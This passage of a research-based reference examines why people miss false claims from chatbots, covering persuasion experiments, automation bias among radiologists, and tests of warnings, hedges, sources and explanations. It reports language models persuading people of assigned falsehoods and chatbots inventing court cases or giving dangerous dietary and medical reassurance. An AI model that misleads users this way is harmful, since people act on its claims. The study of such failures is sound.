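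An agent cannot test everything, so the most important tests are those just before a step it cannot undo. Gemini could have moved one file and checked the result before moving the others. It could also have copied the files and checked the copies before deleting the originals. With the folder missing, the copies would have gone wrong, but Gupta would still have had his files. Like a backup, this method protects files even when nobody has anticipated the false premise.

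Some false claims can't be checked by listing a folder's contents. A fresh session can help with these because it removes the text the model would otherwise build on. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 gave 1,251 wrong answers, and it recognized the false claims supporting 1,086 of them when asked about those claims separately. The question has to leave out the original answer, because wording such as "you said 13 is a factor of 9677, is that right?" puts the error back into the conversation.

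Models in the running-total experiment also did better when they were given only the most recent turns. But the latest total contained everything they needed from earlier turns. In a programming job, removing the oldest text from an agent's context may also remove the user's request.

Rechecking a claim in a fresh session is weaker than verification because the same model answers both times. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 in a new session whether Willis Smith had attended Dartmouth, it said he had and added that he graduated in 1917. ChatGPT failed to recognize 63% of its false claims about prime numbers. The study also doesn't report how often a fresh session rejects a true claim, which would matter to anyone using this check on a large scale.

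The same weakness can affect medical advice. If Scott Winters's complaint is accurate, ChatGPT kept explaining his symptoms in ways that fitted its earlier diagnosis of dysautonomia. The complaint cannot show whether that diagnosis caused the later reassurance, but planted errors have had that kind of effect in experiments. If he had described the dizziness in a new chat without mentioning dysautonomia, ChatGPT might have given a different explanation or the same one.

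## Whether people notice a false starting point

People can expose a false claim by starting a fresh chat, searching the web or calling a pharmacist, but each takes effort. People rarely do this for every answer they read, and mostly check when something seems wrong. Telling users to check therefore protects them only if false claims look suspicious to them, or if they also check claims that look fine.

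### True and false answers read alike

If the Earth were the size of a billiard ball, Mount Everest would stand about 0.04 millimetres high. In conversations that Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) recorded for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, GPT-5 gave figures such as 0.15 millimetres. The sentence reads the same with either number, so a reader who doesn't do the calculation can't tell which is right.

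*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers from a language model, with its explanations, and estimated the chance that each was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the models had assigned internally to their answers. The table shows how often a right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

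| Model | Using the model's internal probability | Using people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% |

People did only slightly better than Pandey and colleagues' classifier, which was trained on features a reader can see and scored 55% on a different model's answers. The models' internal probabilities contained much more information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations didn't convey it. People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions.

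In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations from about 100 words to about 30 to a single sentence, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with the longest explanations and 57% with the single sentence, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

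These models are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right. The same optimism would mislead people less often in ordinary use, where a larger share of answers is right, but it would not help them find the wrong ones.

### People ask about what they do not know

People can also catch an error by comparing it with what they already know, but they mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know. Four experiments by Jones and colleagues show how much prior knowledge helps.

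In each experiment, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard enough that average accuracy in the first two experiments was 49%, about what guessing would give. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The advisor was usually a language model, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements.

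By pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated how often a model would talk people out of their first answer.

| First answer | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right, so the model argued for a falsehood | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong, so the model argued for the truth | 83% | 77% |

People who were 50% confident gave up right answers as readily as wrong ones. Those who were 90% confident were more likely to keep right answers than wrong ones, which suggests that they had some knowledge to test the model's argument against. Even so, the model would have persuaded most of them to give up a right answer.

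Few participants had that protection on any given question. They were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. The error rate would be lower for everyday facts, because the researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong. Still, someone who checks a chatbot's claim against a confident memory may be relying on a memory that is wrong.

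Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject got more of its questions right at first, but they were no better at resisting the model's arguments. This is weak evidence about real experts, since only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced". Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat better at resisting the arguments.

### Attention goes to the task

Lack of knowledge can't explain every missed error, because people also accept false answers that they could disprove with simple arithmetic. A well-known puzzle asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say ten cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The correct answer is five cents. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven problems of this kind, each with a tempting wrong answer.

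In the first of three studies, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an AI assistant built on GPT-4o. For each problem, the assistant gave, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

| | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

People opened the assistant on slightly more than half of the problems. When it was wrong, those who opened it gave its answer 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the assistant's influence, because many of them would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, but it includes people who never opened the assistant. If the assistant affected only the problems where people opened it, it lowered accuracy on those by about 27 percentage points.

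The people with an assistant also rated their confidence higher, at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those working alone. Their confidence did not reliably fall when the assistant gave them more wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. The term may be stronger than the evidence supports. The studies recorded only people's answers, so they can't distinguish someone who never considered the problem from someone who read the explanation and found it convincing.

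Their third study gives better evidence that attention matters. The researchers offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after each problem whether they had solved it. These participants rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others. Both groups had the same assistant and the same kind of problems, so many people in the second group could probably have caught more errors if they had tried harder. The study can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Even with both, people accepted most of the wrong answers.

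In the second study, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem. They solved fewer problems, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that time pressure made them worse at telling the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones.

People whose assistant was wrong half the time still solved about 51% of the problems on average, compared with 46% for those who worked alone. By these figures, they would have done as well as people working alone if the assistant had been right only 36% of the time. Its wrong answers did limited damage because they were often the same mistakes people would have made without it. By contrast, few people would think of seasoning food with sodium bromide by themselves.

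Participants in these studies had nothing to do but solve the problem. Someone who asks a chatbot for one fact while preparing a court filing or a job interview has other things to think about, and may give that fact even less attention.

### A false premise can explain what follows

Unlike a wrong answer to a puzzle, a false premise often starts a longer line of reasoning, and the steps that follow from it seem to confirm it. Steven Schwartz's failed search for *Varghese* and the repeated dizzy spells described in Scott Winters's complaint were warning signs, but the false premise in each case seemed to explain them.

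People can keep relying on a false premise after they learn that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a 1994 study by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain features such as the smoke when they answered questions about the fire.

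One explanation is that learning the closet was empty rules out the paint and gas without giving readers another cause for the fire. Johnson and Seifert found that readers relied less on the withdrawn information when the correction also gave evidence of another cause, such as arson. By the same reasoning, telling Winters only that he did not have dysautonomia would have left his dizziness unexplained, and he might have gone on resting. The diagnosis of blood clots gave him a different explanation and a different treatment.

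The warehouse fire was invented and the readers had nothing at stake, so the experiment can't show how strongly a chatbot's withdrawn claim would affect a real decision. It does point to a danger in correcting only the claim. A person who has already built a diet or a tapering plan on a false answer needs to revisit the plan too.

### Feedback comes late and can raise trust too far

Someone who can't judge a claim in advance may still learn from experience whether to trust its source. Jones and colleagues tested this by making the advisor always right, always wrong or right half the time in the first four conversations. In some versions, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. The table shows how often participants switched to a language model's answer in the fifth conversation, where the model always disagreed with them.

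| Experiment | Average confidence in first answer | Feedback | Model right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, used the question each participant felt least sure about. Without feedback, people were as likely to follow a model that had been wrong four times as one that had been right four times. With feedback, they became more cautious about the bad model, but most still followed it. Some might have switched anyway because they were so unsure. The researchers put the rate expected by chance at about 40%.

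In the third experiment, a harder test of persuasion, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. The fifth question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model always argued for a falsehood. With feedback, 67% of participants followed the model that had been right before, and 21% followed the one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference between those two could be due to chance.

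Feedback therefore protected people from the consistently wrong model, but seems to have made them more vulnerable to the other model. After participants learned that this model had been right four times, it persuaded two-thirds of them to abandon a correct answer they had been about 95% confident in. This comparison suggests that learning a model was right can increase trust in it, although Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained.

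Most users' experience is probably closer to that of the second group. If a model is right 98% of the time, 92% of its users will get four right answers in a row. They would correctly learn from feedback that the model is usually right, and would then encounter the rare error after a long run of correct answers.

The first experiment gives one measurement of how much acceptance rises with accuracy, which the invented table of harmful acts near the start of this reference left open. When the fifth answer was false, participants accepted it 96% of the time from the model that had always been right, and 71% of the time from the model that had been right half the time. These rates come from only 24 and 21 people, but even if they are accurate, a better model does less harm overall. People who accept 96% of false claims from a model with a 2% error rate accept about two per 100 answers, compared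 with about 35 for people who accept 71% of them from a model with a 50% error rate.

People sometimes noticed false claims without feedback. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, participants who initially disagreed with the model adopted its answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. Even so, the model that argued for the false answers was just as persuasive in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

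Some participants saw only a one-line message that claimed to give the right answer. These messages persuaded people much less often than conversations did, but people accepted false messages about as often as true ones. Being able to question the advisor apparently helped people recognize the truth but also exposed them to more persuasive falsehoods.

Outside the laboratory, feedback is rarely so quick or clear. Bromide takes weeks to build up in the body, and a person who follows poor career advice may never learn whether it lost them a job. People can also blame a bad result on something else. Bowen Wan's symptoms were feedback on her tapering plan, but her parents allege that ChatGPT explained them as her brain adjusting.

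### Language models compared with human advisors

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced some of the language models with human advisors. All the participants got feedback. Across all five conversations, including those in which they had agreed from the start, participants ended up agreeing with the language model 83% of the time and with the human advisor 65%. In the first conversation, when participants disagreed with the advisor and knew nothing about its record, the model persuaded them 83% of the time and the human advisor 50%.

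The researchers called both the model and the human advisors "an advisor", but 94% of the people who talked to the model guessed that it was an AI system. Its messages were typically about four times as long as a person's. The human advisors were other participants, who often knew no more about the questions than the people they were advising. In about half of the conversations, these advisors had to argue against their own first answer, so the result does not show that people would trust a chatbot over a doctor.

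Participants resisted false claims more often when they came from a person than from a language model. In the fifth conversation, human advisors succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. The language model succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. People may struggle to defend something they believe to be false, while the model never gave up its assigned position in this experiment.

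The percentages in all four experiments are poor estimates of how often chatbots mislead people in daily life. An ordinary chatbot has not been told to win an argument and may admit doubt when a user objects. In the few conversations where a language model gave in, it persuaded only 8% of the participants who had disagreed with it, compared with 71% when it held its position. Participants also had no money or health at stake. Comparisons between groups, such as participants with and without feedback, are more informative because each group faced the same artificial conditions.

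### When experts receive wrong advice

Experts should be harder to mislead because they have knowledge that most users lack. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over contrary evidence. Researchers have studied it closely in radiology, where the evidence is an image the expert can see.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, though the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

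| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestions were right, but it made a large difference when they were wrong. A hospital that tested its staff only with accurate suggestions would therefore have little idea who could catch an error. Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

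The experiment does not show how much worse participants did with wrong suggestions than they would have done alone. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, it compared wrong suggestions with right ones. Some of the gap must therefore come from right suggestions helping. Sánchez adds that the share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in systems that hospitals use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

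A 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked at brain scans on which the AI had marked harmless features as aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with the false marks. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. This is good evidence that expertise can protect people, but the nine readers were split into three groups, so it rests on very few experts.

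False reassurance may be harder to resist than a false alarm. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Readers can inspect a spot that the AI wrongly marks, but they have no reason to look again where it marks nothing. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually large share of errors, so the size of the drop may be different in ordinary screening.

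Language models give doctors conclusions in prose instead of marks on an image. In a randomized trial in Sánchez's review, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six written cases. Some could consult ordinary suggestions from a language model, while others could consult suggestions that contained serious planted errors for three of the cases. The physicians with the planted errors reasoned less accurately. All of them had the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

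Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that, in a larger simulated study, wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without advice. They also report that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. The cardiologists who used AMIE may have done well because they could compare its claims with a patient's chart. Without such a record, checking a proposed diagnosis can take almost as much work as making one.

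People defer to bad advice from human experts as well as from AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, credited either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A patient may therefore be no more likely to notice wrong advice from a confident specialist than from a chatbot.

Doctors can also trust AI too little. Rejecting everything a model suggests would keep them from being misled by it, but they would also lose its correct answers. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement, five radiology societies warn of people rejecting an algorithm's information as well as of automation bias. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases. Their median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without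 it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little, but some may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impressions.

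## Whether warnings, sources and explanations help people catch errors

People often miss false claims when they have only the answer to go on. Designers have tried to help by adding warnings, links to sources or explanations. These aids can change what people think of the answer, whether they check it, or what they do. In a June 2026 review of the research, Blanchard and colleagues separate these effects, defining scepticism as recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking, as distinct from verification and reliance.

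People can doubt an AI's answer, check it or rely on it without doing the other two. Suppose a museum's chatbot wrongly gives Monday as an opening day. One visitor doubts this but doesn't look it up, and goes on Tuesday to be safe. A tour guide has no doubts, but her employer requires her to check every opening time in the city's official guide, and she plans her day from that instead. A student relies on the answer and turns up on Monday, without doubting or checking it. People can also try to check a claim and fail, as Steven Schwartz did when he couldn't find one of the cases ChatGPT had invented and cited it anyway.

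Most studies do not separate reliance from verification or scepticism. All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table examine reliance, and ten examine nothing else. Six also examine verification, two also examine scepticism, and none covers all three. If people accept fewer wrong answers after a warning, a study that measures only reliance can't show whether they checked more or just became warier.

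Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so a good test of an aid is whether it widens the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

### General warnings

ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested this warning in a randomized trial of medical students who used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, some with the warning and some without. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the warning made no significant difference to how far the students followed ChatGPT's advice.

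Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and others in which criticism of AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. This is unsurprising, because a general warning gives people no reason to check one sentence before another.

A disclaimer that pointed to a specific alternative worked better. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) reports an experiment with 32 people and four simulated voice assistants. Each person read out four questions about medicines and heard harmful advice every time. Half of the answers ended with a disclaimer that the information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor". People said they would contact a health professional after 19 of the 64 answers with the disclaimer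 and 4 of the 64 without it.

Participants only stated what they would do, and in 54 of all 128 answers they still chose to follow the harmful advice. In interviews, some said they would stop taking the disclaimer seriously if they heard it every time. One liked it because "real companies always have a disclaimer", which suggests a warning can make a product look more trustworthy.

### Stated uncertainty

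A hedge applies to one answer, so it can show people where to be careful, and it can greatly change how much they rely on that answer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people would rely on a language model's answer to a trivia question instead of looking it up. People relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", although the two phrases seem similar.

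In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In one of these groups, half of the answers contained a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but". In another, the hedges were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but". The third saw no hedges. People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right than people who saw its answers without hedges. The impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

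The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was wrong. People may have done better because the hedges prompted them to check other sources, which they were free to use. If so, the same hedges would help less when people have no other sources to check.

Hedges should help more if they appear mainly on wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues also tried explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, and Blanchard and colleagues report that this helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The method depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. The small Apple model's confidence was not, because its ratings were close to certainty for every answer.

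### Sources, explanations and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues compared explanations and source links in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, chosen because fewer than half of an earlier group had answered them correctly. Participants saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Each answer appeared alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both the explanation and the links.

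| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Gap, in percentage points | −11.0 | −4.6 | +5.2 | +3.0 |

When people saw only the answers, they accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions where the wrong answer sounds more plausible. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in wrong answers accepted.

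Most people gained little from the links directly, because 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but opened none and 19.5% for people who had no links. By these figures, a little under half of the improvement came from answers where people opened no links. The people who opened links may also have been more careful to begin with, and most of them still gave the wrong answer.

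The links in this experiment led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Links that don't support the answer, like many in Google's AI summaries, could therefore do harm.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions were not randomly assigned, so some of this difference may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. Such highlighting would not help people catch a false claim that is consistent with the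 rest of the answer, as most claims in a snowballed answer are.

### Arguments for and against an answer

An explanation usually argues for one side. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether people judge AI answers more accurately when they also see the case against. The participants, in five groups of 25, were high school graduates who knew some science but could seldom solve the problems, which came from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

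| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

In Palod and colleagues' results, people who saw the full reasoning told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw the two-sided explanation did. The results therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation really helped. The full-reasoning group improved by accepting more right answers, while the two-sided group also rejected more wrong ones.

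The paper also claims that one-sided explanations and displayed reasoning increase "false trust" (the share of accepted answers that are wrong), but this share was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance. The two-sided explanation is promising but needs a larger trial.

Participants' ratings were a poor guide to which aids helped them. They rated 83.0% of the one-sided explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written those explanations afterwards. They gave the same rating to only 56.5% of the full reasoning texts, which the first model had generated while working out its answer. A company that chose between these aids by customer satisfaction would probably pick the one-sided explanation, even though it was the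 only aid in the table with which people accepted more wrong answers than they did with no aid.

### Questions before the answer

A chatbot can also ask about the user's needs before it answers. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested how this affects the attention people give to the answer. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with a list of requirements. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person then saw three recommendations, two of which broke one of the listed requirements. For example, a lock had to be in place within a week, but the recommended plan took two weeks.

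| | Right answers accepted unchanged | Wrong answers accepted unchanged | Average time spent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 61% | 39% | 81 seconds |
| Two questions first | 76% | 52% | 55 seconds |

The assistant's questions made people accept more answers, both correct and flawed, and the gap between the two hardly changed, from 22 percentage points to 24. People accepted 60% of answers with an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the error was in another part. For example, if the assistant had asked whether they wanted to fit the lock themselves, and the plan respected their choice, they were less likely to object that the lock would arrive late.

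Bickmore and colleagues found something similar with their voice assistants, which repeated each question before answering it. People chose to follow the harmful advice in 33 of 64 cases when the assistant repeated the question correctly, and in 21 of 64 when it garbled the question. In both studies, people seem to have taken signs that the system understood them as evidence that its answer was right.

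Zheng and colleagues wrote the answers in advance and planted the errors, so their experiment can't show whether questions lead to better answers. In ordinary use, a question could prevent an error by bringing out a fact the model lacked. A developer would have to weigh the errors that questions prevent against the additional errors people overlook.

### Deciding first, and knowing where a system fails

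Cognitive forcing functions are features that make people think before they accept a suggestion, for instance by having them give their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), whose experiment Blanchard and colleagues include, tested such features in decisions about nutrition and found that they can reduce overreliance. Zheng and colleagues note that users tend to rate these features less favourably, so companies have a commercial reason to leave them out.

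Jones and colleagues' experiments showed that having an answer of one's own gives limited protection against a model that argues. The nutrition experiment used suggestions, which may be easier to resist than conversations.

People can also learn in advance what kinds of mistake a system makes. In experiments, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people short descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. Blanchard and colleagues report that the descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the system appropriately in three kinds of task.

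Schwartz's case suggests why describing a specific failure might work better than a general warning. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" fits his false premise that ChatGPT was a search engine, because search engines make mistakes too. "ChatGPT can invent court cases" would have contradicted that premise and given him a different explanation for a case he couldn't find. But people can only describe failures they have already discovered, and each new model may fail in different ways.

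### Making an error cheaper to find

Blanchard and colleagues think the more reliable aids make an answer easier to check, and that directing people to the riskier claims also helps. This fits the earlier rule of weighing the effort of a check against the loss it is likely to prevent. A link reduces the effort. A description of typical failures raises the reader's estimate of the chance of error, but only for some claims. A general warning raises that estimate slightly for every claim and doesn't make any of them easier to check. An ordinary explanation may lower the estimate without making the claim any easier to check.

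The pattern is still a hypothesis. Few of the studies recorded whether people checked anything. Kim and colleagues did, and found that acceptance of wrong answers also fell somewhat among people who opened no links. The two-sided explanation also gave people no outside source to check.

The salt substitute can illustrate how the aids differ. Suppose the man in Seattle had read only "bromide can replace chloride". The table is a thought experiment, since nobody tested these aids on him.

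| Aid | What it could have exposed |
|---|---|
| "ChatGPT can make mistakes" | Nothing about bromide in particular |
| A link to a chemistry page | Nothing, because the page would confirm the sentence |
| A link to a label for pool chemicals | That people use sodium bromide to treat water |
| A link to a page on toxicity | That eating it is dangerous |
| An explanation that the two ions have the same charge and nearly the same size | Nothing, and it might make the swap look safer |
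| "What will you use it for?" | That he planned to eat it |

A source would have helped only if it covered bromide in the body and he had opened it. An argument against the swap would have helped more than the explanation in the table if it had mentioned that bromide builds up.

Of the aids in the table, only the question could have given the model the missing fact. It would have protected him only if the model then used his reply to withdraw the suggestion. If the model had asked, learned that he wanted a seasoning and still recommended sodium bromide, the experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that he might have trusted the answer more. The order also matters, because if a reply suggests sodium bromide and asks for context at the same time, as in the journalists' test, a person in a hurry could take the suggestion and ignore the request.

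### What extra caution costs

An aid can reduce overreliance without helping people judge answers better. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) in which 400 people worked on logic problems and numerical estimates with advice from a language model. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw highlights on words where the model's uncertainty was high, and some got advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each aid reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but the aids generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. In some groups, people became more confident after making poor decisions.

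When an aid also makes people reject right answers, the harm depends on how often the system is right. The next table applies Kim and colleagues' measured acceptance rates to a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 900 of them right. It assumes the rates would stay the same with a more accurate system, which they might not.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 605 | 78 |
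| With explanation | 704 | 83 |
| With sources | 661 | 68 |
| With both | 719 | 77 |

Sources alone are better than the bare answer in both columns, so the only trade-off is the time people spend reading them. Compared with sources plus an explanation, sources alone prevent about nine wrong acceptances but lead people to reject about 58 more right answers. Leaving out the explanation is therefore worth it only if accepting a wrong answer does at least 6.7 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. That could easily be true for a wrong dose of a medicine, but probably not for a wrong museum opening time.
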